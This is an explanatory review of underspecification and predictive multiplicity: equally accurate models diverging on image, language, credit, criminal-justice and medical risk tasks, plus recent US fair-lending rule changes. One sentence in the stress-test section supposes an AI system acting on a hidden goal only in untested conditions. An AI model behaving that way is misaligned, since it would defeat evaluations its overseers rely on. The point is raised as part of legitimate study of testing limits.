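One familiar reason models fail is that the wrong feature predicts the label in the training data. In one collection of skin photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious lesions, and a network learned to rely on the ink. The most accurate model on such data has to use the marks, so every retrained copy should have the same defect. With underspecification, however, training can produce both good and bad models that score equally well on the standard test, so retrained copies should fail to different degrees.

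To tell the two explanations apart, D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of a model, usually changing only the random seed, and checked that the copies did about equally well on the standard test. They then ran *stress tests*, which measure behaviour that the standard test leaves out. Some measured accuracy separately for subgroups, such as people with different skin types. Others used changed inputs, such as blurred photographs, or altered one detail of an input, such as the gender of a pronoun, to see whether the output changed. The sign of underspecification was that results varied much more between copies on the stress tests than on the standard test.

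In one experiment, researchers trained 50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on the usual photographs and on badly corrupted versions.

| Photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
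| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The spread in accuracy on pixelated photographs was more than 20 times the spread on unaltered ones. A network one standard deviation above the average recognised about 22% of the pixelated photographs, and a network one standard deviation below recognised about 17%. Pixelation therefore harmed all the networks, but how badly depended on the seed. The changed-brightness results show that underspecification is more severe for some changes in conditions than for others.

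In the medical example, D'Amour and colleagues tested ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random starting weights for the last stage of training. The test used 3,712 photographs from familiar types of camera and 287 from a type that was absent from the training data. The ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more from network to network on the new camera, and the smaller sample would not easily explain the difference (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the networks assigned similarly reliable probabilities on each familiar camera, but their probabilities on the new one were wrong in different ways. A hospital with this type of camera could get a noticeably better or worse system depending on the random starting weights.

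The evidence from skin photographs was weaker. Across ten retrained networks, accuracy for some skin types varied more than overall accuracy did, but chance could explain the variation for three of the four types tested. For the fourth, the p-value was 0.03, but four independent tests have about an 11% chance of producing at least one value that low by luck. D'Amour and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

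Language models gave clearer results. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model with 340 million parameters, from five different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The stress test used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to someone with a named occupation, but the wording made the answer clear without gender stereotypes. For each model, the researchers calculated the correlation between its tendency to link "she" with an occupation and the share of women in that occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. It had ranged from 0.31 to 0.55 in earlier research on different kinds of system, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the system. Accuracy gave almost no indication of which models relied more on stereotypes.

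Near-duplicate features can produce underspecification in simple linear models. In genetics, for example, many variants are so highly correlated that analysts sort them into clusters and keep one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues made 1,000 such selections at random and used each to build a linear model that predicts eye pressure. The models were about equally accurate for British participants in a large health study, but their accuracy varied much more for participants classified as non-British. The correlation between the models' rankings in the two groups was only 0.135. As with the thermometers, a variant that is only correlated with the one that affects eye pressure is a good substitute only while the correlation holds.

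### What later studies have added

Variation between seeds also makes it harder to tell whether one method is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), which describes itself as preliminary, uses simulations to estimate how much stronger the evidence must be in medical imaging when this variation is included. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and a researcher trains two methods once each. The measured gap between them then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points from the seeds alone. The researcher can reduce this by training each method several times, but not by testing on more patients.

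Differences between models trained from different seeds are evidence of underspecification only if the models are about equally good. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measures how far apart the output probabilities of language models are, including copies of one 410-million-parameter model trained from different seeds. Two copies were much further from the rest than the others were from each other. But both had sudden jumps in loss during training and were outliers in performance, so they would not belong in a Rashomon set with a small tolerance.

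In a September 2026 preprint, Apicella and colleagues also examined cases in which networks agree. Using the pools of 100 networks described earlier, they compared *feature attributions*, scores for how much each input feature contributed to the prediction, for each pair of networks that gave a test case the same label. They calculated these scores with four standard methods. One measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature, and another covers up parts of the input and records how the output changes.

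Apicella and colleagues listed each network's highest-scoring features and measured the share that two lists had in common. In the data set with 21 features, the top 20% is about four features, so two networks that agree on the label and share two of those four have an overlap of 0.5. They repeated the comparison for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features and for ten tolerances between 0.1 and 3 percentage points.

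On the three tabular data sets, networks with different starting weights generally had less overlap than those that differed only in data order or dropout. Different starting weights also tended to produce smaller Rashomon sets, because the networks' accuracies were more spread out. On spoken letters, for example, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 to 1.8 points with different starting weights and 0.9 to 1.2 with different data orders. The smaller sets therefore had more disagreement in both attributions and predictions.

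The pattern was weaker for photographs, where the overlap hardly changed as the tolerance increased. Apicella and colleagues used one kind of network for the tabular data and another for the photographs, so they cannot tell whether the data or the network design explains the difference. Their review of other research mentions one possible remedy, more training data, which Poiret and colleagues (2023) found tends to make explanations within a Rashomon set more stable.

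### Why different attributions may not mean different mechanisms

Apicella and colleagues treat low overlap between two networks' attributions as evidence that the networks associate a prediction with different features, but not as conclusive evidence that the networks have different causal mechanisms.

Attribution methods often disagree about the same network and the same input, so a difference between two lists of top features may partly reflect the method. A cut-off can also exaggerate a small difference. Suppose each list keeps the top four features, and the fourth and fifth have scores of 0.101 and 0.100. A tiny change in the network can swap them and lower the overlap between the lists from 1 to 0.75.

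Two models can also have matching attributions but different mechanisms, because an attribution gives only one score per feature and cannot fully describe how a network combines its features. Scrambling an input or testing on images from a new camera gives more direct evidence, because it shows how the model behaves when conditions change. However, these tests do not identify the internal process that produced the behaviour.

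### What equal test performance implies

The experiments support only the claim that two models with the same error on one population may have different errors on another. Such models will not necessarily behave differently, and the networks tested at changed brightness remained fairly similar.

If a new population resembles the test population, the rate at which two models disagree on the test population limits how often they can disagree on the new one. Suppose they disagree on 2% of test cases, and no kind of case is more than five times as common in the new population as in the test population. They can then disagree on at most 5 × 2% = 10% of the new cases. But the test rate doesn't limit how often they disagree on kinds of cases that never occur in the test population, such as photographs from an unfamiliar camera.

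This suggests developers could solve the problem by using a broader test set. This works when they know what to include. For example, a test with one broken thermometer would separate the models in the earlier example. In many of D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, some models did well on both the standard test and the stress test, so a developer could train several copies and keep one that passes both.

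However, the extra data must measure what the models disagree about, and more data of the same kind may not do that. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, in which an infected person passes on the disease at a rate of β per day and stays infectious for D days. In the early weeks, cases grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, which is 10% both when β = 0.2 and D = 10 and when β = 0.6 and D = 2. The two versions fit the early case counts almost equally well, but the first predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 1.5%. A study of how long patients stay infectious could show which version is right, but counting early cases more accurately would help very little.

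Developers also have to anticipate every relevant condition, and passing one stress test is weak evidence that a model will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 versions of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and all of them scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. They then ran a dozen stress tests with difficulties such as spelling mistakes, added negations and numerical reasoning. Except between tests aimed at the same weakness, the correlations between results were at most about 0.5, and many were close to zero. If half of all models pass each of ten unrelated tests, only about one in a thousand passes all ten. Tests for hidden goals in AI systems have the same problem, since a system might act on such a goal only in conditions that nobody tested.

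A theoretical result suggests that no test set fixed in advance could reveal every model's weaknesses. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified neural network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. For any particular network, they could construct a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled its error but hardly affected an equally accurate network with different random weights. Each network's weakness therefore depends on random choices made during training. But these shifts are worst cases, designed with full knowledge of the network, and ordinary changes in conditions may seldom resemble them.

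In his later comment on Breiman, D'Amour recommends stress tests to state requirements more precisely, along with better data collection and constraints based on knowledge of the subject. The building manager, for instance, knows that thermometers sometimes fail and could require the model to give both thermometers equal weight. If one broke, the loss would then triple instead of growing almost ninefold.

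## Credit scoring and criminal justice

Equally accurate models can disagree about ordinary defendants and loan applicants. Cooper and colleagues illustrated this by training 100 logistic regressions on the COMPAS records, each on a different random sample of the same cases, and comparing their predictions for two people. All 100 models predicted that the first person would reoffend, but they disagreed about the second, so that person's prediction would depend almost entirely on which model a court used.

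### Predictions from 101 resampled models

In their main experiments, Cooper and colleagues set aside part of each data set for testing and drew 101 random resamples of the rest. They trained a model on each resample, had all 101 models classify the same test cases, and repeated this for ten different train-test splits. The self-consistency of a test case ranged from about 0.5, when the models were evenly divided, to 1, when they all agreed.

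For random forests trained on COMPAS, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, so for each of them at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. Nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, which means their predictions were effectively random. The distribution was almost identical across racial groups. On Old Adult, an older census data set that researchers use to test income predictions, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women. These figures describe a training process and not a Rashomon set, because the models did not have to fall within a tolerance of the best model's performance.

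Cooper and colleagues then built a system that gives the majority prediction only if self-consistency is at least 0.75, which requires at least 87 of the 101 models to agree. Otherwise, it abstains. With random forests on COMPAS, it would abstain for almost half of the people. A second version replaces each model with a bagged ensemble. This makes the predictions more stable, so the system abstains less often but makes more mistakes.

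On Old Adult, a single random forest misclassified 17% of people on average. The first version misclassified 8% of the people it classified, and the second 14%. Among the people the first version declined to classify, the error rate was close to 40%. Much of the improvement therefore came from leaving out people the models would often have misclassified.

### How much unfairness remained

Researchers often test a model for unfairness by comparing its error rates between groups. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the model labels positive, such as people who did not reoffend but were predicted to. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it labels negative. The table shows three of the results. Its error rates for the abstaining systems cover only the people those systems classified.

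| Data and error rate | Group | Average single model | Abstaining system | Abstaining system with bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, false positives | Non-white | 14.7% | 11.4% | 12.9% |
| | White | 12.6% | 8.4% | 11.1% |
| New York mortgages, false negatives | Hispanic or Latino | 10.1% | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| | Other | 9.4% | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| Old Adult, false negatives | Men | 11.6% | 7.6% | 10.7% |
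| | Women | 5.3% | 3.5% | 4.9% |

Cooper and colleagues conclude that almost all the data sets they tested are close to fair once one accounts for arbitrariness, with Old Adult one of two exceptions. This overall result surprised them because earlier studies had reported much larger gaps for COMPAS. They explain that individual models had very different error rates for the same groups, so a study that trains only a few models can find a large gap by chance.

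In the COMPAS and mortgage results, the gap was already small for the average single model, and the first abstaining system made it slightly larger, so these results don't show that abstaining removed the unfairness. The relative difference grew more. For New York mortgages, the false negative rate for Hispanic or Latino applicants was 7% higher than for other applicants with the average model, and 50% higher with the abstaining system.

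The average gap also doesn't show how unfair a single deployed model would be. If half of the possible models disadvantage one group and half disadvantage the other, the average gap may be zero even though every model is unfair to someone. Cooper and colleagues warn that the average may not be the gap of any individual model, and they recommend an ensemble partly because a lender could use it. But the lender must still decide about the people the ensemble declines to classify, and a human reviewer may treat the groups less equally than the models did.

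### What lending data can show

Cooper and colleagues' mortgage data sets are much larger than COMPAS, with 244,107 records from New York and 576,978 from Texas, all from 2017. They found small gaps in error rates in both states. The New York models were random forests, again with no accuracy tolerance, and the system abstained about equally often for both ethnic groups. On German Credit, a much smaller and older benchmark, differences between groups were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

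These figures compare groups, so they do not measure how many applicants one model would approve and another would reject. The number of near-optimal trees that TreeFARMS found for the FICO credit records does not measure this either.

The mortgage records show whether lenders approved each application, not whether the borrower repaid, so a model that fits them well reproduces past lenders' decisions. Repayment data usually cover only people who got a loan. Two models may therefore be equally accurate for past borrowers but disagree about the kinds of applicants the lender used to reject, and the lender has no repayment data on those applicants to show which model is right.

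The choice of model matters most for applicants near the approval threshold. Suppose an applicant's estimated chance of repaying varies across retrained models, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If her average estimate is one point above the threshold, about 37% of the models will reject her, compared with about 0.14% if it is nine points above.

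People with *thin files*, meaning short credit histories or few accounts, may face a different problem. George and colleagues found that predictions tend to vary more for people with few similar cases in the data, but thin files can be common. If thousands of young applicants have nearly empty records, a model has many similar cases to learn from but little information to tell the applicants apart, so it gives most of them nearly the same estimate. If that estimate is close to the threshold, a small change in the model could switch the decision for the whole group. The mortgage records cannot be used to test this, because the public files for 2017 contain no credit histories.

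Conflicting models also make rejections harder to explain. A lender might tell an applicant what she must change to get approved, even though an equally accurate model might have approved her without any change. Marx and colleagues use this case to argue for reporting predictive multiplicity.

### Prisoners released in Catalonia

The most detailed evidence from a system in use concerns RisCanvi, a tool Catalan prisons have used since 2009. It uses 43 facts about a prisoner to rate their risk of reoffending as low, medium or high, and prison staff consider the rating when assessing requests for parole or changes to the conditions of a sentence.

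*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, published in June 2026, uses data on 17,542 prison releases between 2010 and 2019. It counts people as reoffending only if they returned to prison within five years to serve a sentence for a new crime, whereas many American data sets count a new arrest. Applying this definition by hand is slow, so the researchers wrote a program to do it, and its labels exactly matched the existing ones for releases from 2010 to 2015.

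The researchers then looked for scoring systems, which are linear models with whole-number weights. They did not allow negative weights, so progress in rehabilitation never raises a prisoner's score. They first used integer programming to search for the most accurate scoring system, using ten random seeds. Starting from each result, they searched for other models within a set tolerance that had the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. With a tolerance of one percentage point, they kept 78 models. The searches ran out of time before proving that any model was the best, so the pool does not contain the whole Rashomon set.

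For 1,881 people released in 2019, two models drawn at random from the pool gave the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of the people. The models' weights varied substantially, but their predictions agreed because they mostly made the same mistakes. They disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

### The worst case for equally accurate models

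To judge whether 91% is high, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* derives the lowest average agreement that any collection of K models can have, given their average error. Suppose r of the models are wrong about a person. Each of these disagrees with each model that is right, so r(K − r) pairs disagree about that person. Averaged over everyone, this number is largest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across people. If μ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ is the fractional part of μ, then

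average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

The four linear classifiers in the earlier 100-case example reach this limit. With K = 4, μ = 1 and δ = 0, the formula gives 0.5, which equals their self-consistency. Black, Raghavan and Barocas had already derived a related bound in 2022 for models that all have the same error.

For the Catalan data, the most accurate scoring systems were wrong about 35% of the people released in 2019. If 78 models had that average error, the formula would guarantee only 54% agreement. The observed agreement was 91%, and the gap between observed and guaranteed agreement widened as the tolerance rose to five percentage points. So even if we know that many models are about equally accurate, we know little about how often they disagree.

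However, the 91% may partly reflect how the researchers built the pool. They suggest that banning negative weights and requiring similar error rates across groups ruled out models that would have disagreed more. The 78 models also learned from the same releases, and Frohnapfel and colleagues found that models trained on the same people can agree even where either outcome is equally likely. Cooper and colleagues' random forests, trained on different resamples of COMPAS, agreed much less, though the model class and data also differed.

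### Which figure answers which question

The high worst-case figures for COMPAS and the mild result from Catalonia are compatible. The 44% that Marx and colleagues found for one COMPAS data set measures ambiguity, so it is comparable to the roughly 30% of people in the Catalan data for whom the 78 models did not all give the same prediction, rather than to the 9% of cases on which two random models disagree.

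The 9% is the relevant figure for a prison service that wants to know how many ratings would change if it had picked another model from the pool. A prisoner who wants to contest his rating needs to know whether any acceptable model would have given him a lower one. A search of the pool can find such a model but cannot rule one out. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* makes a similar distinction and leaves an exact search for each person to future work. Its results also come from only one prison system and one class of models.

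The paper proposes giving each prisoner the lowest score that any model in the pool assigns. It argues that overestimating risk harms the prisoner, who usually cannot see the scoring rule and so cannot show that an equally valid model would have been more lenient. Compared with the average scoring system from the first search, this policy reduced the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%. The tool in use has a false negative rate of 84%.

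The policy was also more accurate overall, with 71% of predictions correct instead of 65%, but this doesn't show that taking the lowest of several scores is a good way to resolve disagreements in general. People who reoffended made up about 55% of the training cases and 29% of the test cases, because the researchers could not yet confirm which people released in 2015–2018 had stayed out of prison for five years. Models trained on such data are likely to predict reoffending too often, so anything that lowers the scores should help. Raising the threshold of a single model might have had a similar effect.

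### Whether a lender must use a fairer model

Models with the same accuracy can favour different groups. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi, 2021) constructs an example with two classifiers that are both 80% accurate but disagree on 29% of cases. With one classifier, the share of people who wrongly get the favourable outcome is 32 percentage points higher in the first group than in the second. With the other, it is 25 points lower in the first group. A developer who chose between them on accuracy alone would leave it to chance which group benefits.

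In American law, such a choice can matter under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, which makes some policies unlawful because of their effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026) describes the three-step test that the housing department, HUD, adopted in 2013. The plaintiff must first prove that a practice has a discriminatory effect, and the defendant must then prove that it is necessary for a legitimate interest. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a practice with a less discriminatory effect could serve the same interest.

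A Rashomon set could serve as evidence at the third step. Suppose a lender's model has an error of 20% and approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. If a plaintiff finds a model with the same error that approves 60% of white applicants and 52% of Black applicants, the lender can hardly defend the larger gap on accuracy grounds. It could still argue that the new model is less profitable or harder to explain. The test as stated does not require a lender to search for such a model in advance, but a lender that doesn't search risks a plaintiff finding one.

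According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) developed methods for finding less discriminatory models within the Rashomon set, and Dai and colleagues (2025) found that a model drawn from the set at random may be much more discriminatory than the fairest one. A developer who trains only one model is therefore unlikely to get the fairest one, which is a reason to search for it deliberately.

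However, a model with a smaller gap on the data used for the search may not have a smaller gap on new data. Suppose 100 equally accurate models all have a true gap of five percentage points, and each measured gap is off by an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The smallest measured gap will typically be about 2.5 points, even though none of the models is fairer than the others. In practice the errors are correlated because the models are tested on the same applicants, but choosing the best of many measurements still exaggerates the improvement. A lender or plaintiff should therefore check the chosen model on new cases.

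The Catalan results show how much such a check can matter. On the training data, the scoring systems from the first search had an average gap of 30 percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest false positive rates. On the people released in 2019, the gap was 2.5 points, even before any search for fairer models. Taking the lowest score from the pool of fairer models reduced it to 0.5 points, but the gap in false negative rates was 5.9 points either way.

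Small groups make these gaps hard to measure. Women accounted for less than 4% of all releases, so the 2019 test set probably included about 70 women, of whom perhaps 20 to 30 reoffended. Changing the prediction for one woman who reoffended would move the false negative rate for women by three to five percentage points. A court that wanted proof that a model was less discriminatory would need a much larger sample.

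### What US regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

For nearly 50 years, disparate impact was part of Regulation B, the main federal regulation on discrimination in lending, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) traces this "effects test" to the regulation's 1977 text. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. ABA Banking Journal's *HUD proposes to remove disparate impact from Fair Housing Act rule* (2026) reports that two federal bank regulators and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then removed disparate impact from their documents and examinations.

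The CFPB then published a new version of Regulation B on April 22, 2026. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains the Bureau's reasoning. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the Bureau reads this phrase as covering intentional discrimination but not effects. It also argues that holding lenders liable for effects may push them to balance outcomes by race, which could conflict with the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. A lender can still violate the rule by using a neutral criterion as a proxy for race if it intends to disadvantage people of that race.

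Under this reading, a lender does not violate the Act just by keeping a model when an equally accurate one would produce a smaller racial gap. Mondaq's *CFPB Significantly Revises Equal Credit Opportunity Act Rule, Regulation B* concludes that lenders no longer need to guard against unintentional discrimination from changing credit models. That conclusion is too broad if it is meant to cover other laws. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* explains that the rule, which took effect on July 21, 2026, leaves the Fair Housing Act and state laws unchanged. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured by a home. The change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business loans.

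In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting its disparate-impact rule and leaving the standard to the courts. This would remove HUD's version of the three-step test but would not overturn the Supreme Court's decision. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

As federal agencies withdraw, private plaintiffs and the states have a larger role. They may struggle to prove that a fairer model exists, because they usually lack the lender's data and cannot retrain its model. The Supreme Court has also never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims. National Law Review's *CFPB Issues New Fair Lending Rule on Disparate Impact Discrimination and Other Topics* notes that a federal appeals court recently let such a suit against a credit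 union proceed.

On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts to block the changes to Regulation B, including the removal of the effects test. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

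## Medical predictions for individual patients

General practitioners in England use the QRISK tool to estimate a patient's chance of developing cardiovascular disease, such as a heart attack or stroke, within ten years. The 2014 national guideline set the threshold for a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, at an estimated risk of 10%. A patient whom one model puts at 9% and another at 11% would get different advice depending on which model was used.

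### Nineteen models for the same patients

*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) compared 19 models on the records of 3.66 million patients from 391 general practices. The models included QRISK3 (a newer version of the tool) and 12 families of machine-learning models. The researchers judged accuracy mainly by the *C statistic*. Among all pairs of patients in which only one developed the disease, this is the share in which the model assigned that patient the higher risk. All the models scored about 0.87.

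The models' estimates for individual patients were much less similar. For patients with a QRISK3 risk of about 10%, one random forest estimated risks of 2.9% to 9.2%, and one neural network estimated 2.4% to 7.2%. Of the 223,815 patients with a QRISK3 risk above 7.5%, 57.8% would fall below that level under another model. Of the 691,664 at or below 7.5%, 13.6% would move above it.

Part of this disagreement arises because the models handle incomplete records differently. Many patients leave their practice or die within the ten years, so nobody knows whether they would have developed the disease. Statisticians call these records *censored*. QRISK3 accounts for censoring, but the logistic and machine-learning models treated these patients as free of disease. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 1% chance per year of developing the disease, and half of them move away after two years. Their true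 ten-year risk is 9.6%, but the records contain only about 58 cases, so a model that ignores censoring estimates the risk at 5.8%.

The C statistic cannot detect this error because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. If a model halves everyone's predicted risk, the ranking stays the same. A doctor who applies a 10% threshold also needs the percentages to be right, so the models that ignored censoring were not as good as QRISK3 for this purpose. However, censoring does not explain all the disagreement. When Li and colleagues removed the censored patients, the predicted risks changed in size but still varied as much between models.

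### What a model includes

Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, avoided the problem of censoring by using the same kind of survival model throughout. Using data from 3.86 million patients, they started with the variables in QRISK2, the version in use at the time, and added more information in steps. The table shows the range containing the middle 95% of new estimates for women whose risk in the first model was between 9% and 10%.

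| Model | What it adds | New estimates | C statistic for all women |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Variables in QRISK2 | 9–10% | 0.86 |
| B | Variables in QRISK3, such as migraine and severe mental illness | 8.0–13.5% | 0.87 |
| C | Alcohol abuse, anxiety, a heart condition, and numbers of recent medical records and prescriptions | 7.7–16.1% | 0.87 |
| D | Calendar year | 4.9–15.0% | 0.87 |
| E | Region of England | 4.6–15.5% | 0.87 |
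| F | Same model as E, but with more realistic values for missing measurements | 4.4–16.3% | 0.87 |

For these women, the ordinary 95% confidence interval in model A ran on average from 9.1% to 9.9%. That interval accounts for chance in the data but is calculated as if the researchers had chosen the right variables, so it doesn't show how much a different choice would change the predictions.

Calendar year made the largest difference because cardiovascular disease was becoming less common. With the other variables held constant, the rate fell by about 4% a year, or about a third over a decade. Pate and colleagues estimated that model A would put 6.65 million people in England above the statin threshold in 2016, and that model F would move 3.8 million of them below it.

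Models A and F are therefore poor examples of equally valid alternatives, because A leaves out a measurable trend. *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions* concludes that the models in clinical use in the UK may overestimate risk for this reason. Pate and colleagues found an even steeper fall, of about 6% a year, among people who were already taking statins. This is evidence against the objection that the trend comes from wider use of statins and so may not apply to untreated patients. Pate and colleagues' figure for 2016 assumes that the trend continued, because their records ended in 2015.

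The step from A to B is a better illustration of multiplicity. Both sets of variables came from versions of the same official tool, and their C statistics are nearly the same, yet a woman just below the threshold with one set could have a predicted risk of 8% or 13% with the other. The practice where a patient is registered can also affect the prediction. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* found that individual QRISK3 predictions changed substantially after the model accounted for differences between general practices.

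### How many patients a stable model needs

Researchers who use the same variables and method will still get different models from different samples of patients. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020) measured how much these models differ in *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*. They treated the records of 1.87 million women as a complete population, drew 1,000 random samples of a given size, and fitted the same kind of model to each. They then used all 1,000 models to score a separate group of women.

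The table shows how much the score varied for a typical woman whose risk was 9–10% according to a model fitted to the whole population. The spread is the difference between the 5th and 95th percentiles of her 1,000 scores. The last column gives the chance that a patient whose risk is 14–15% would get a score below the 10% threshold.

| Patients in each sample | C statistic, middle 95% of models | Spread at 9–10% risk | Chance of crossing the threshold |
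|---|---|---|---|
| 1,434 | 0.802–0.864 | 14.4 points | 26.9% |
| 2,954 | 0.856–0.867 | 9.6 points | 16.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.865–0.868 | 5.2 points | 2.5% |
| 50,000 | 0.867–0.868 | 2.3 points | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.868 | 1.6 points | under 0.01% |

The spread shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of patients, so ten times as many patients reduce it to about a third. The smallest sample in the table is the minimum size given by a published formula for limiting overfitting, and the next smallest meets an older rule of thumb of ten cases of disease per predictor. Both are far too small to give individual patients stable scores.

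With 10,000 patients, nearly all the models had C statistics within 0.003 of each other, but a typical woman's scores still varied by five points. The spread was only slightly smaller, at 4.3 points, among the third of models with the highest C statistics.

QRISK3's developers had data on about four million women. The American *pooled cohort equations*, which US guidelines recommend for the same purpose, came from data on far fewer women, 9,098 white and 2,641 African-American. The American equations differ from the models in this experiment, so the spreads in the table do not apply to them exactly. But sampling variation alone is good reason to expect less stable scores for African-American patients.

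### Riley and Collins's stability checks

Most researchers have no population of two million from which to draw new samples. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend a check that needs only the original data:

1. Draw patients at random from the data, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. This is a *bootstrap sample*.
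2. Build a model on it with the original procedure, including any selection of variables and tuning of settings.
3. Use this model to predict the risk of every patient in the original data.
4. Repeat at least 200 times.

The researcher then plots each patient's new predictions against the prediction from the original model. If the model is stable, the points form a narrow band along the diagonal. A wide vertical scatter at some level of risk means that patients with that prediction might have received a very different one if the model had been developed on another sample. Riley and Collins also compute the average distance between a patient's new predictions and the original one, and compare it across subgroups such as men and women.

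In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) applied the check to data on 40,830 people who had suffered a heart attack, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. For a patient with a predicted risk of death of 20%, the refitted models gave risks of about 15% to 25%. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure with only 500 of the patients, the range for such a patient was about 0% to 80%. This instability could not be seen from the C statistic, which was 0.80 with the full data and 0.82 with the small sample.

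They also report that, with 500 patients and a treatment threshold of 10%, some people whose original prediction was 20% had a 15–20% chance of falling below the threshold when the model was refitted. A wide range of predictions does not always affect treatment, though, because the whole range may lie on one side of the threshold.

Machine-learning methods can be less stable than regression on small samples. Riley and Collins built a random forest on 752 of the heart-attack patients with the default software settings, and its predictions changed by 4.7 percentage points on average when they refitted it. Predictions from a regression with a penalty on large coefficients changed by 1.9 points. Limiting the forest's trees to three levels reduced its average change to 1.9 points, so the settings mattered more than the type of model. Setting aside 300 patients to correct the forest's probabilities,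 a common practice, raised the figure to 4.5 points, mainly because fewer patients were left to build the forest.

Like the self-consistency of Cooper and colleagues, the check describes a training procedure, not a Rashomon set. It also repeats the researcher's choices in every refit. If the original model leaves out the calendar year, all 200 refitted models will too, and they may give similar risk estimates that are all too high.

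### Fifty networks for every scan

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* studied 1,500 neural networks trained to classify medical images across five tasks. For each of 20 combinations of task and network design, 50 networks differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The researchers trained the other 500 to compare small and large networks.

The table shows how often the networks were wrong and how often two of them disagreed. The ranges cover the four network designs, except for the X-ray error, which comes from the comparison of small and large networks.

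| Task | Training images | Test images | Average error | Two networks disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 11,959 | 3,421 | about 1% | under 1% |
| Abdominal CT scans | 34,561 | 8,825 | 5–8% | 4–7% |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | 1,000 | 9–14% | 4–6% |
| Chest X-rays | 223,414 | 500 | about 17% | 3–4% |
| Breast ultrasound | 546 | 156 | 12–16% | 7–11% |

The share of test images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for one design on breast ultrasound. In the breast ultrasound case, two randomly chosen networks disagreed on only about 11% of the images.

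The claim that these networks are equally valid depends on the statistical test. The paper's main test found only two of the 1,000 networks to be significantly worse than the best one of their kind, but that test can miss large gaps in accuracy when there are few test images. A second test is stricter because it compares networks image by image. In one set of CT networks, it found only 12% of the others to be statistically indistinguishable from the best on the test images. Comparing networks with the best one is probably too strict, because part of the lead that the best of 50 networks has on a particular set of images is due to luck. When the researchers instead compared the others with the first network they had trained, 67% were indistinguishable from it.

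The researchers also tested whether larger networks disagree more. Black, Raghavan and Barocas had argued that they might, because a more flexible model can draw more intricate boundaries between classes. The researchers compared two versions of one design, with 5.3 million and 19.5 million parameters. On retinal scans and breast ultrasound, the larger version was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points. On the other three tasks, accuracy and agreement hardly changed. They conclude that extra capacity reduces disagreement when it improves accuracy.

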